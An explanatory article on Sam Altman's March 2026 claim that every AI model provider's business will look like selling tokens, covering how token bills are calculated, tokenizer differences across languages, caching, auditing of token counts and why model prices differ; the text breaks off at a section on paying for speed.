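# Sam Altman's claim that every AI model provider's business will look like selling tokens

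## What Altman said and what the claim means

On 11 March 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a conference in Washington that, like OpenAI's own business, "the business of every other model provider is going to look like selling tokens". A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes, and providers count tokens to measure use. Some providers bill customers by use, some charge a fixed monthly fee, some show advertisements, and the largest do more than one of these.

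Press reports mostly led with the comparison Altman attached to this sentence, that people would buy intelligence on a meter, like electricity or water. That is a slightly different claim, because the prediction about meters could turn out to be wrong, while under one interpretation the sentence about selling tokens could hardly be false.

### The setting and the question

The conference was the U.S. Infrastructure Summit, hosted by the asset manager BlackRock and Global Infrastructure Partners, an infrastructure investor that BlackRock owns. BlackRock's *2026 Infrastructure Summit* (2026) describes a gathering of policymakers, executives and labour leaders, and puts the investment that American infrastructure needs at roughly $10 trillion. Adebayo Ogunlesi, who heads Global Infrastructure Partners, interviewed Altman. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* pointed out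 that Ogunlesi also sits on OpenAI's board. In Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, a transcript of about half an hour of the conversation, Ogunlesi says "we" when he asks about the chip OpenAI is designing. Altman was therefore talking to people who finance and build power stations and data centres, and a director of his own company was asking the questions. This helps to explain why he spoke at length about capacity and hardly at all about price lists, though it is no reason to disbelieve him.

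OpenAI had announced a $110 billion funding round two weeks earlier, with Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners, and Ogunlesi asked what the company was spending the money on. Altman said it was going to infrastructure, which OpenAI needs a great deal of, has to commit to far in advance, and pays for before the revenue arrives. Ogunlesi then asked him to explain "compute is revenues", a line he had often heard Altman use. (Compute is processing power, which comes from chips in data centres.) Altman began his reply with the sentence about selling tokens.

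So Altman was explaining why more data centres should mean more income. Chips run the models that produce tokens, and customers pay for what those tokens do for them. A provider that runs short of chips has to turn customers away. In June, Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) also described limited compute as a ceiling on AI companies' revenue growth. Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* reports that Friar endorsed a rule of thumb that one gigawatt of data-centre capacity brings in about $10 billion of revenue.

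### The terms

A model provider is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that runs AI models and sells access to them. Training is the process that creates a model, and inference is the much shorter process of running the trained model to produce an answer. Altman compared training to the 22 years a person spends growing up and getting an education, and inference to the second that the educated adult needs to answer a physics question. Inference produces the tokens that customers buy.

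Customers use a model in two main ways. Other companies' software sends it requests through an API, an interface for programs, and the provider normally meters this use and bills per token, so the charge rises with the amount used. People who open ChatGPT in a browser or on a phone mostly either pay nothing or have a flat plan, which has a fixed monthly fee and usage limits. The best-known flat plan is ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month.

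The tokens that providers bill for are units of text, though some news reports have been unclear about this. IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell*, for instance, describes them as units of computational effort. A large model does far more computation per token than a small one, so a provider that charged the same price per token for both would lose money on the large model or overcharge for the small one.

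### Tokens that differ, and the comparison with electricity

Altman immediately added that tokens would not all cost the same. They may come from bigger or smaller models and involve more or less reasoning (working through intermediate steps before answering). The models may run all the time in the background to help the customer, or only when needed, which he presented as the choice for people who want to pay less. They may also do a great deal of work on one valuable problem, at a cost of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and "someday billions".

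These differences affect a bill in two ways. The size of the model changes the price of each token. More reasoning, constant background work and long work on a single problem mostly change how many tokens the customer pays for. Altman ran the two together, which is natural in conversation, but a customer needs to know both to work out what a job will cost.

The last item on his list sounded the most fanciful in March, but less so by the autumn. Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), a Chinese digest of an interview he gave in October, reports that he put the cost of compute for one mathematical proof, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, at around $10 million. He put OpenAI's total spending on mathematics research at several hundred million. This shows that a single problem can use millions of dollars' worth of compute, but not that customers will pay that much,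 since OpenAI was using its own compute for its own research.

Altman then said that OpenAI expects intelligence to become a utility like power and water, saying that "people buy it from us on a meter" and use it for whatever they like. The comparison is good in one respect. A power company spends heavily on plant before it sells anything, then recovers that spending gradually through a unit price that includes a share of the fixed costs. OpenAI has the same problem on a larger scale. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says AI will eventually be sold like electricity and water* (2026) gives its data-centre commitments as roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years. Metering appeals to a seller in that position because income rises whenever use does.

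The likeness is weaker in other respects. A kilowatt-hour is equally useful whichever power station produced it, but Altman had just explained that tokens are not interchangeable in this way. Household electricity and water also tend to come from a local monopoly with regulated prices, whereas AI providers compete and set their own. Later in the talk, he gave a reason to expect some convergence. He thinks the science behind capable models will become common knowledge, simple enough to fit on a T-shirt, and that providers will differ most in how much infrastructure they have. If he is right, that supports his extension of the claim to every other provider, because companies using the same science would sell much the same product. But he also expected lasting differences in how usable the models are and how well they fit into customers' work, and customers don't choose a water company for those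 reasons.

### Two readings

Several outlets interpreted the remarks as a forecast of how customers would be billed. Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026) described a pricing model that would charge customers for the tokens they use. IBTimes UK went further and said Altman predicted that people would buy intelligence "by the unit rather than through subscriptions".

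The contrast with subscriptions is the outlet's addition. In Rev's transcript, Altman never mentions subscriptions, ChatGPT's free tier or Plus. The transcript starts partway through the conversation, but *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also covers remarks outside it, which concern what AI will be able to do and don't mention subscriptions. A few minutes before the token sentence, Altman listed advertising, which doesn't charge users for what they use, among OpenAI's new business models, and said it was perhaps not the most profitable thing the company could do. Three months later, in a talk at Stanford reported by 李 in *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则，而智能将成为人类社会的下一代公用事业*, he again called intelligence a future utility, but he also imagined something like an "OpenAI subscription" that would connect to all of a person's devices and run agents in the background.

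It helps, then, to separate two things that "selling tokens" could mean.

On the billing reading, Altman's claim predicts that customers will pay by the token, which can be checked against price lists, contracts and company accounts. Providers of flat plans also count usage to enforce limits, so counting alone does not make a plan metered. On a metered plan, each additional token costs the customer money. On a flat plan, additional tokens cost nothing until the customer reaches the limit, after which the service slows down, stops or starts to charge. Evidence for the billing reading would be a growing share of the industry's revenue coming from customers who pay for each additional bit of use. It would count against the reading if flat fees, advertisements or charges for finished work held or increased their share.

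On the production reading, tokens are what a provider makes and what its earnings ultimately depend on, however it bills customers. Airlines similarly produce seat-miles and track the cost and revenue of each one, but passengers buy tickets to a destination, and some pay with loyalty points. On this reading, Altman's claim is close to true by definition. A model provider is a company that runs models and sells access to them, and running a language model consists of processing tokens, so whatever the company earns from access, it earns from tokens. A free chat that carries an advertisement would count as selling tokens, as would a $20 subscription, and it is hard to think of any pricing scheme that would not.

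The production reading still suggests that revenue will follow compute, though the link is weaker when customers don't pay by the token. If a Plus subscriber asks twice as many questions this month, OpenAI produces more tokens and earns the same $20. Even so, people inside the company do talk about tokens as its output. In the interview summarised by Podcast Digest, Friar complained that there were "just not enough tokens available". She also said that revenue split about evenly between businesses and consumers, who usually pay flat fees.

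Altman probably meant both production and billing, and saw no need to distinguish them for an audience that cared about capacity. The question he was answering, about compute and revenue, suggests production, as does the loose phrase "look like". His mention of a meter suggests billing, as does his remark about customers who want to pay less. The billing reading is the one worth testing, and his words about the meter are enough to attribute it to him. He gave no date, however, so what happened to prices during 2026 can show a direction but cannot settle whether he was right. Huxiu also reports that by October he was saying he disliked billing by the token.

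In the March talk, Altman said large companies in India had asked him how much capacity they could buy and how long they could reserve it. Reserved capacity fits neither metered billing nor a monthly fee. A customer may well pay for it whether or not it uses any tokens. OpenAI would be selling the means of producing tokens, which fits the production reading but is not much like a household water bill.

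### "Too cheap to meter"

A few minutes before he spoke of selling intelligence on a meter, Altman said that OpenAI wanted to make it "too cheap to meter". Taken literally, the two statements conflict, because a service is too cheap to meter when measuring each customer's use isn't worth the cost. The seller of such a service does better to charge a flat fee, or to charge nothing and earn money some other way.

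The phrase "too cheap to meter" comes from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who told science writers in 1954 that their children would have such electricity at home. NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the US nuclear regulator's history of the phrase, recounts how it became a catchphrase for impossibly optimistic promises about nuclear power, and Terzic (2018), in *Is power ever too cheap to meter?*, calls the promise so far unfulfilled. Altman told the summit it was an old phrase from the energy industry "that didn't quite work".

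He had been more confident eight months earlier. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, he said the industry seemed about to deliver on the phrase, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *'Intelligence too cheap to meter' is AI's next frontier, Sam Altman says*. He said the cost of each unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold in each of the previous five years. That compounds to a fall of at least 100,000 times, enough to cut the price of a $1,000 job to one cent. At the summit, he said that getting the same answer to a hard problem had become about 1,000 times cheaper between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and its latest, GPT-5.4. He put the interval at 16 months, then added that it might have been a little longer.

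The o1 comparison gives the cost of a fixed result, not the price of a token. An answer can get cheaper even if no listed token price changes, because a newer model may reach the same answer in fewer tokens, or a small new model may match a large old one. This removes part of the conflict between "too cheap to meter", which describes how little a given piece of thinking will cost, and "on a meter", which describes how the seller counts what it sells.

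The rest depends on how much people use. Axios reports Altman saying that a little over six years earlier OpenAI's heaviest user used about 100,000 tokens a month, and that the top user's figure had since grown a millionfold, which would be about 100 billion. Even with a 100,000-fold fall in cost, the heaviest user's bill would have risen tenfold. This is only an illustration, because the periods do not quite match and a unit of intelligence is not a token. But it shows why a seller would keep charging heavy users by the token however far the unit cost fell, while for somebody who asks a few questions a day, counting tokens may already be more trouble than it is worth.

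Altman did not spell out such a division, though his remarks are most consistent if he had something like it in mind, with everyday questions nearly free and large jobs billed by usage. But wherever intelligence does become too cheap to meter, customers will not pay by the token, and his claim, read as a prediction about billing, will be wrong about them.

### Scarcity, and the first critics

The earliest hostile reactions were about people who could not pay. Gizmodo said the image of a meter brought to mind someone unable to pay their "intelligence bill". Blaze Media's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* (2026) objected that Altman was likening a commercial product to services that people need to live and that many regard as a human right. It also said that when he talked of flooding the market, he apparently meant doing so through OpenAI.

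Altman had partly answered this in the same reply. He argued that demand for AI is climbing steeply and that supply cannot catch up quickly, because companies have to commit to data centres so far ahead. If there is too little compute, he said, either OpenAI has nothing left to sell, or the price gets very high and the product "kind of goes to rich people", or society decides centrally which uses deserve the limited supply. He thinks such central decisions almost always go badly. He concluded that the best course is to build enough compute to avoid all three outcomes.

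Altman's account of what a shortage does to prices is ordinary economics and hard to fault. He was also making the case for building data centres, which he needs, to the people who pay for them. But more supply pushes prices down only if providers have to pass on their savings, which depends on how hard they compete, and some people cannot afford even a low price. Countries that treat electricity and water as necessities usually give such people further help, such as a subsidised tariff or limits on when a supplier may cut off a household. Altman proposed nothing similar at the summit. OpenAI's closest equivalent is the free version of ChatGPT, which advertising helps to pay for.

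Gizmodo argued that calling AI a utility tacitly admits that it will need public subsidy, since other utilities receive it. It recalled that Friar had earlier spoken of a federal "backstop" for OpenAI's data-centre financing, and that Altman had said he expected the government to end up as insurer of last resort, before both retreated from the idea. Gizmodo's argument is an inference about motive. Altman did not draw that conclusion himself, and the transcript contains no request for public money. The underlying worry about financing was better founded, because OpenAI had just dropped a planned expansion of its Stargate data-centre project in Texas over trouble with the financing, and a plan to flood the market depends on continued funding.

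Altman's later remarks make the happy outcome look further away. At Stanford in June, according to 李, he said that the world faced a huge shortage of computing resources and that in some sense it would last for as long as AI kept improving. His reasons were that people use more of a thing when it gets cheaper and that one person might soon keep a hundred agents busy. Axios reported that he also said that week that cost had become the second most common concern he heard from customers. If shortage is the normal condition, his customers should plan for the high prices he warned of in March rather than count on avoiding them.

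## How a token bill is calculated

Suppose a company runs its customer help desk on GPT-6.2 Astra, the model OpenAI recommends for most work that needs reasoning. When a customer types a question, the company's software sends it to OpenAI through the API. The software also sends standing instructions, some reference material and the conversation so far, because the model starts each request afresh. The question is usually the smallest part of the request. The company pays for all the text it sends, though not always at the same rate, and for everything the model writes in reply.

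### From text to tokens

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) describes the most common way to build one. Developers start with very small pieces of text, find the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of writing, and merge it into a new piece. They repeat this until the list of pieces reaches the size they want. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay split into several. For example, GPT-5's tokenizer splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into six tokens, and Gemini's splits it into five.

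The model processes these input tokens, usually generates some reasoning, and then writes the answer that the customer sees. OpenAI says the reasoning can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. It does not return the text of the reasoning through the API, but it bills for those tokens as output and reports their number in each response's usage record. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes a similar rule from Google, which includes "thinking tokens" in the price of a Gemini response.

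A model's reasoning can be far longer than its answer. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) describes a test in which eight AI systems produced emojis in response to text. For each item in Bangla, Grok-4-Fast used about 295 output tokens, including reasoning, to produce fewer than three emojis. The other seven systems averaged between 1.4 and 4.4 tokens per emoji.

### The formula and a worked example

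To work out the charge, OpenAI multiplies the number of tokens in each class by that class's price and adds up the results:

**bill = uncached input × input price + cached input × cached-input price + (reasoning + visible output) × output price**

Providers quote prices per million tokens, so the sum of each token count times its price has to be divided by a million. In November 2026, OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gave GPT-6.2 Astra's standard prices as $8 for input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. Cached input is text at the start of a request that the model already processed in a recent one.

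Suppose the help-desk request contains 10,000 input tokens, and 8,000 of them are instructions and reference material already in the cache. The model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a visible answer of 500 tokens, or perhaps 350 to 400 words.

| Class of token | Tokens | Price per million | Cost | Share of bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 2,000 | $8.00 | 1.60 cents | 13% |
| Cached input | 8,000 | $0.40 | 0.32 cents | 3% |
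| Reasoning | 2,000 | $40.00 | 8.00 cents | 67% |
| Visible output | 500 | $40.00 | 2.00 cents | 17% |
| Total | 12,500 | | 11.92 cents | 100% |

Reasoning makes up only 16% of the tokens but two-thirds of this bill, because OpenAI charges for it at the output price. The customer never sees the reasoning text. The answer itself costs two cents. A million requests like this one would cost $119,200, including $80,000 for reasoning.

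The share depends on the request. For a long document with a short, easy question, most of the cost would be input, while for a hard mathematical problem almost all of it would be reasoning. The customer can ask for more or less reasoning effort but does not choose the number of tokens. It can also set a ceiling on output, but if the reasoning uses up the whole allowance, the request ends without an answer and the customer still pays. With a ceiling of 2,000 output tokens, the help-desk company would have paid 9.92 cents and received no answer. OpenAI advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output, which would cost $1 at Astra's price if the model used them all.

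The formula also leaves out a charge for storing text in the cache. For recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for at least 30 minutes. By default, it stores each request up to the end of the latest message, so the 2,000 new tokens in the example could cost 2 cents instead of 1.6, bringing the bill to 12.32 cents. Developers can avoid the extra charge by marking where the reusable text ends.

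OpenAI charges for some items in units other than tokens. A web search costs one cent, plus the price of the tokens that the model reads from the results. The voice model GPT-Live 1.1 has metered billing of the kind Altman described, but it is billed by time, at five cents for each minute of active conversation.

### Why output costs more than input

OpenAI charges five times as much for Astra's output as for its input, mainly because the model can process many input tokens at once but has to write output one token at a time. All of the input is available at the start. Each output token depends on those before it, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) points out that every one requires a pass through the neural network. In the help-desk example, the chips can read the uncached input in one pass or a few large ones, but they need about 2,500 successive passes to write the reasoning and the answer,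 and each pass has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again. Providers reduce the waste by serving many customers together, but writing still uses the hardware less efficiently than reading.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) measured the energy used by open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone can run them. In the models tested, the energy needed to generate text rose in proportion to its length, while the energy needed to process a finished text in one pass hardly depended on its length. The second result cannot hold for very long inputs, which take noticeably more work to process, so providers charge for input too.

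The fivefold ratio is a commercial decision, however, and does not measure cost. When OpenAI first offered cached input, its price list showed a ratio of four for both GPT-4o and its early reasoning model o1-preview.

### Why cached input is cheap

A model calculates intermediate results for each token it reads and uses them to process later tokens. OpenAI stores these results for the beginning of a request. If a later request begins with exactly the same text, the model can load the stored results instead of recalculating them. The match ends at the first difference, so a company that puts the time of day at the top of its instructions loses the discount on everything after it. On recent models, the matching text must also be at least 1,024 tokens long.

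The discount was 50% when OpenAI introduced it and is now 95% on GPT-6.2 Astra. Sending the same 8,000 tokens ten times would cost 64 cents without a cache. With a cache, the first request costs 8 cents, including the storage charge, and the next nine cost 0.32 cents each, for a total of just under 11 cents.

These savings matter most for long conversations and for agents, programs in which a model takes many steps on its own. Each step usually resends the whole history. According to *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026), the total cost without caching therefore grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the cost.

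### A poorer unit than the kilowatt-hour

In July the American broadcaster NPR took up Altman's comparison with electricity. Its article, published by Michigan Public as *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026), suggests that tokens may become the standard measure of how much AI people use and what they pay for it. *Photons = Tokens* takes the comparison literally, because producing each token requires a physical computation that consumes electricity.

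Unlike a kilowatt-hour, which is always 3.6 million joules, a token has no standard size. Each developer decides how its tokenizer splits text, so the same page can produce very different token counts. Roberts and colleagues compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text, taking 50 samples of each kind. The highest and lowest numbers of characters per token differed by about 20–50% for most kinds of text, and by 100% for emojis and long strings of digits. They also tested the common rule that a token is about three-quarters of a word. For the 10,000 most frequent English words, the tokenizers of DeepSeek and Mistral averaged closer to 0.6 words per token, while those of Claude and Gemini were well above 0.75 for the most frequent half of the list. For words picked at random from a dictionary, the averages fell to between 0.35 and 0.45.

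The count can also change when a provider releases a new model. Serval ran 1,997 English news sentences through seven current tokenizers. Six produced between 52,000 and 54,000 tokens, but the one Anthropic uses for its latest generation of Claude models produced 84,000. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found a similar change in Claude 4.7 and 4.8. These models average 3.1 characters of English per token, compared with 4.2 to 4.8 for other tokenizers, including the one used by earlier Claude models. A company that moved to one of the newer models at the same price per token would therefore pay substantially more to send the same documents. It might still spend less overall if the new model needed fewer attempts, but the price list would not show either effect.

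OpenAI's most recent big tokenizer change benefited customers, at least outside English. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compared translations of 2,009 sentences into the languages of India. GPT-4 needed 4.78 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, while GPT-4o, with a vocabulary twice the size, needed 1.57 times as many. For Marathi, the ratio fell from 5.04 to 1.82. The English count hardly changed, so a test in English alone would have missed the cut of about two-thirds in the tokens Hindi speakers had to buy.

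Token counts still differ widely between languages. Developers train tokenizers mostly on English, so text in other languages tends to break into smaller pieces. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, Odia, a language of eastern India, needs five times as many tokens as English. Santali in its own script needs nearly 14 times as many, a slightly higher ratio than on GPT-4's tokenizer. Arimbur and colleagues estimated that a support service handling 100,000 chats on GPT-4o would cost 56,640 rupees (about $600) a month in English, 102,829 in Marathi and 283,601 in Odia. They assumed that the whole conversation, including the reply, is in the local language, so writing the fixed instructions in English would narrow the gap.

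Text in major European languages also costs more than the same text in English. Serval found that French needs 31% to 58% more tokens than English, depending on the tokenizer. Simplified Chinese ranges from 5% fewer tokens than English to 40% more, and it costs more than French with only one of the seven tokenizers.

When the price per token rises with the length of a request, a language that needs more tokens can increase the bill by a larger percentage than it increases the token count. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro on requests under 200,000 tokens, and $4 per million on longer ones. Serval simulated an agent that adds the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens at each step and sends the full history every time, without caching. French needs 41% more tokens than English on the tokenizer he used for this simulation, so the agent crosses the threshold at step 29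 in French and step 41 in English. From step 29 through step 40, each step costs 2.8 times as much in French as in English.

Token counts are still useful as data. NPR's article reports on a working paper by the economists Nicola Borri, Aleh Tsyvinski and Yukun Liu, who studied 380 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter between January 2024 and April 2026. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models and handles around 2% of global use. The economists combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users into one index, then looked for companies whose share prices tended to rise with it. Shares in the companies most sensitive to the index later outperformed those in the least sensitive by about 0.64 percentage points a week.

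Michigan Public cautions that OpenRouter's users are probably sophisticated, heavy users who shop around on price, unlike the average subscriber. Counting in tokens is less of a problem here than it would be for a total, because the economists used growth rates and did not rely on tokens alone. But if many customers switched to a model whose tokenizer splits text more finely, the raw token count would grow even if nobody sent or received more text.

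### When the seller reads the meter

The seller counts tokens on its own machines, whereas a household can read its own electricity meter, and most countries have legal standards for the meter's accuracy. OpenAI publishes a tokenizer library, so its customers can recount the text they send and receive. Anthropic does not publish the tokenizer for its latest Claude models, so Serval had to send 7,991 requests to Anthropic's counting service to measure it. Customers of either company cannot recount reasoning that they cannot see.

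Artola Velasco and colleagues explained in 2025 why this gives providers a reason to overcount, even if they hide only how the text was split. A tokenizer can usually divide the same text in several ways. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", and the provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer gets the same word and pays double. The provider's costs depend on the tokens the model generated, so each extra token it reports is almost pure profit. Competition can strengthen this incentive. A provider that advertised a price 20% below its rival's and overstated its counts by 25% would earn the same as its rival on each answer and win more customers.

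If providers had to disclose how probable each token was, customers could challenge an unlikely split, but a provider could still overcharge them. Artola Velasco and colleagues wrote a simple procedure that splits a few of the longer tokens, runs the model once to check that the result is plausible, and reports the true count if it is not. They also proved that finding the longest plausible split under such a rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case, but a provider does not need the longest split to overcharge.

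They tried this on answers to 600 prompts from a public chatbot site, using models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families. With the smallest Llama model, the procedure could overcharge customers by up to 11.2%, 1.8% or 0.28%, depending on how strictly the settings excluded improbable tokens. It worked only when the models ran at high "temperature", a setting that makes their word choice more random and that people use mainly for creative writing. The researchers ran the models themselves, so the experiment shows that overcounting could be profitable, but not whether any provider does it. A large company would risk its reputation for a small gain, though the researchers answer that the market increasingly includes small providers with less reputation to lose.

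They propose charging by the character, so that the bill doesn't depend on how the provider splits the text and the customer can count the characters. They proved that if a price is a sum of charges for individual tokens, only a charge based on characters removes the incentive to misreport the split. At four characters per token, $40 per million tokens becomes $10 per million characters. A provider could switch without changing its average margin, but the margin would vary from answer to answer. In their simulation with the same Llama model, a provider with a 20% margin still made a profit on 92.4% of its answers. The answers that lost money tended to be in languages other than English, which take more tokens per character.

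Charging by the character would therefore move only part of the extra cost of other languages from customers to providers. The French translations in Serval's test were 18% longer than the English originals, so French customers would still pay 18% more, compared with 45% more under Claude's current tokenizer. *Two Emojis of Difference* found that Bangla needed twice as many tokens per character as English, but fewer tokens per byte, the unit in which computers store text. Bangla speakers would therefore pay more than their share of token costs if a provider charged by the byte, and less if it charged by the character. Under either system, a provider could still earn more by making its model wordier.

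An alternative is to keep charging by the token and check the counts. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a test for an independent auditor. The auditor sends the provider ordinary prompts and compares each reported count with an estimate of how many tokens the model would normally use for that text. Each comparison raises or lowers a running score that starts at 1. If the provider is honest, the differences average out to zero, and the score has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the provider overcounts, the score tends to climb. In experiments, the test detected overcounting after fewer than about 70 answers.

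The auditor needs access to the model's probabilities, which is easy to get with an open-weight model but would require the provider's consent or a legal mandate with a proprietary one. Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that existing rules such as the EU's AI Act deal mainly with safety and fundamental rights rather than the accuracy of bills.

Customers could be overcharged more for hidden reasoning than for the visible answer. In the help-desk example, overstating the visible answer's token count by 11.2% would add less than a quarter of a cent, or about 2% of the bill. Overstating the reasoning count by half would add four cents, or about a third of the bill. According to *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025), a provider can inflate the reasoning count either by reporting a number that is too high or by padding the reasoning with low-effort or irrelevant text.

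*CoIn* (2025) tries to catch both without exposing the reasoning to the customer. The provider supplies a coded fingerprint of each hidden token, linked so that an auditor can verify their number, and a second check looks for passages that have little to do with the question or the answer. It detected inflated counts with a success rate of up to 94.7%. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* proposes estimating how long the reasoning should have been and comparing that with the bill. This can expose gross overcharging, but legitimate reasoning varies so much in length that modest padding would be hard to distinguish from the longer reasoning a difficult question needs. *Token Inflation* (2026) showed that dishonest providers could evade three published auditing schemes, and concluded that firmer proof would require trusted hardware that ties the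 count to the computation.

The most recent proposal, *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), has the provider issue a digitally signed receipt for each request, which an auditor can later match against the invoice. In tests with five models, this added less than a tenth of a second per request, and the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempts to cheat it. Overhead is therefore not much of an obstacle to itemised, checkable bills. But a receipt is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, and even a perfectly accurate meter would count padding, because the model did generate those tokens. A customer who wants to know whether a provider's model reasons at greater length than a job needs has to compare what the finished job costs elsewhere.

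## Why some tokens cost more than others

In November 2026, OpenAI's cheapest text output cost 25 cents per million tokens and its most expensive cost $300, or 1,200 times as much. Most of that range comes from model size, the only difference on Altman's list that mainly changes the price of each token rather than the number bought. The rest comes from how soon the customer needs the output, which Altman didn't mention and which can change the price by up to 12 times.

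### Bigger and smaller models

A model produces each token by running the text through its parameters, the numbers set during training. Each parameter used requires about one multiplication and one addition, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token, and one that uses a trillion needs ten times as many. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. This reduces the arithmetic, but the provider still has to keep all the parameters in the chips' memory.

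The chips also have to fetch the parameters from memory on every pass, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Suppose each of those 100 billion parameters takes one byte and the chips can read 8 terabytes a second. One pass then takes at least an eightieth of a second, so a customer served alone gets at most 80 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units are mostly idle. If the provider serves 50 customers in the same pass, it fetches the parameters once for all of them, and the same chips produce up to 4,000 tokens a second. The saving stops growing once the arithmetic units are busy. Each customer's stored intermediate results also take up memory, and customers with different texts cannot share them.

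A bigger model therefore costs more per token on both counts. A popular model costs less per token to serve than a rarely used one of the same size. The table gives standard prices from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Pricing* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

| Provider | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 |
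| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon (from 1 December 2026) | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $15.00 |
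| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1.50 |

Luna's price comes from OpenAI's September list, because the November list gives only its discounted rates, which had not changed.

OpenAI and Anthropic both charge 80 times as much for their most expensive model here as for their cheapest. None of the three price lists gives model sizes, so we can't check how closely price follows size. Size very likely explains much of the difference, but each price also includes a margin, which the provider can change at any time. Until 30 November, Google gave customers half of their spending on Gemini 4 Carbon back as credits, which reduced the price to $2 for input and $10 for output. The next day the price doubled, although the model's size had not changed.

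Other prices are also hard to explain by size. OpenAI charges twice as much for GPT-6 Cyber, a security model with restricted access, as for GPT-6 Astra, at $20 and $100. Its restricted life-sciences model costs the same as GPT-6 Astra. When a Haiku 5.5 prompt is longer than 100,000 tokens, Anthropic charges five times as much for every token in the request, so one extra token can raise the cost of the input from one cent to five. Long prompts take more computation per token, but the increase is gradual. On Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one.

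OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Luna have the same per-token prices as Anthropic's Fable, Sonnet and Haiku, respectively. The bills can still differ, because Anthropic's latest tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens.

### More reasoning

Altman said that tokens may use more or less reasoning, "which also makes them more or less expensive". On current price lists, more reasoning makes an answer more expensive but doesn't change the price per token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five settings for reasoning effort, from low to max, but only one set of token prices.

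His description fits some earlier models better. ScriptByAI lists o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, at $15 for input and $60 for output, and o1-pro, which used more computation to think harder, at ten times as much. OpenAI's o3-pro also cost ten times as much as o3. OpenAI still uses the name "Pro", but the GPT-6 Pro on its rate card for ChatGPT is GPT-6 Astra at the usual price of $10 for input and $50 for output.

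To see how effort and model size combine, suppose a task has 10,000 uncached input tokens and a 500-token visible answer. The model generates 1,000 reasoning tokens at low effort and 20,000 at high effort. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning counts are within the range OpenAI gives.

| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.18 cents | 1.13 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.5 cents | 22.5 cents |
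| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 cents | 90 cents |

High effort multiplies each bill by 6.4, although token prices stay the same. Sol at high effort costs 61% more than Astra at low effort, even though Sol's tokens are a quarter of the price of Astra's. The largest bill in the table is more than 500 times the smallest.

Different models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries, which lowers the cost per task. According to APIYI, which resells access to models, OpenAI reported that Astra used about 70% fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while each token cost 2.5 times as much. These figures imply a bill about 25% lower.

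An independent test by the firm Artificial Analysis, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found a smaller benefit. With both models running at maximum effort on a set of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra cost about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored two points higher. The tasks were probably different from OpenAI's, so the two results don't contradict each other. In both tests, a buyer would have learned little about the cost of the tasks from the 2.5-fold rise in token price.

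A single very long response can be expensive. Gemini 4 models can write up to a million tokens in one response, which would cost $20 on Carbon. Google Cloud doesn't normally charge for failed requests, but since 13 November, when a response longer than 32,000 tokens times out, it has charged for the tokens the customer can still retrieve.

### Paying for speed

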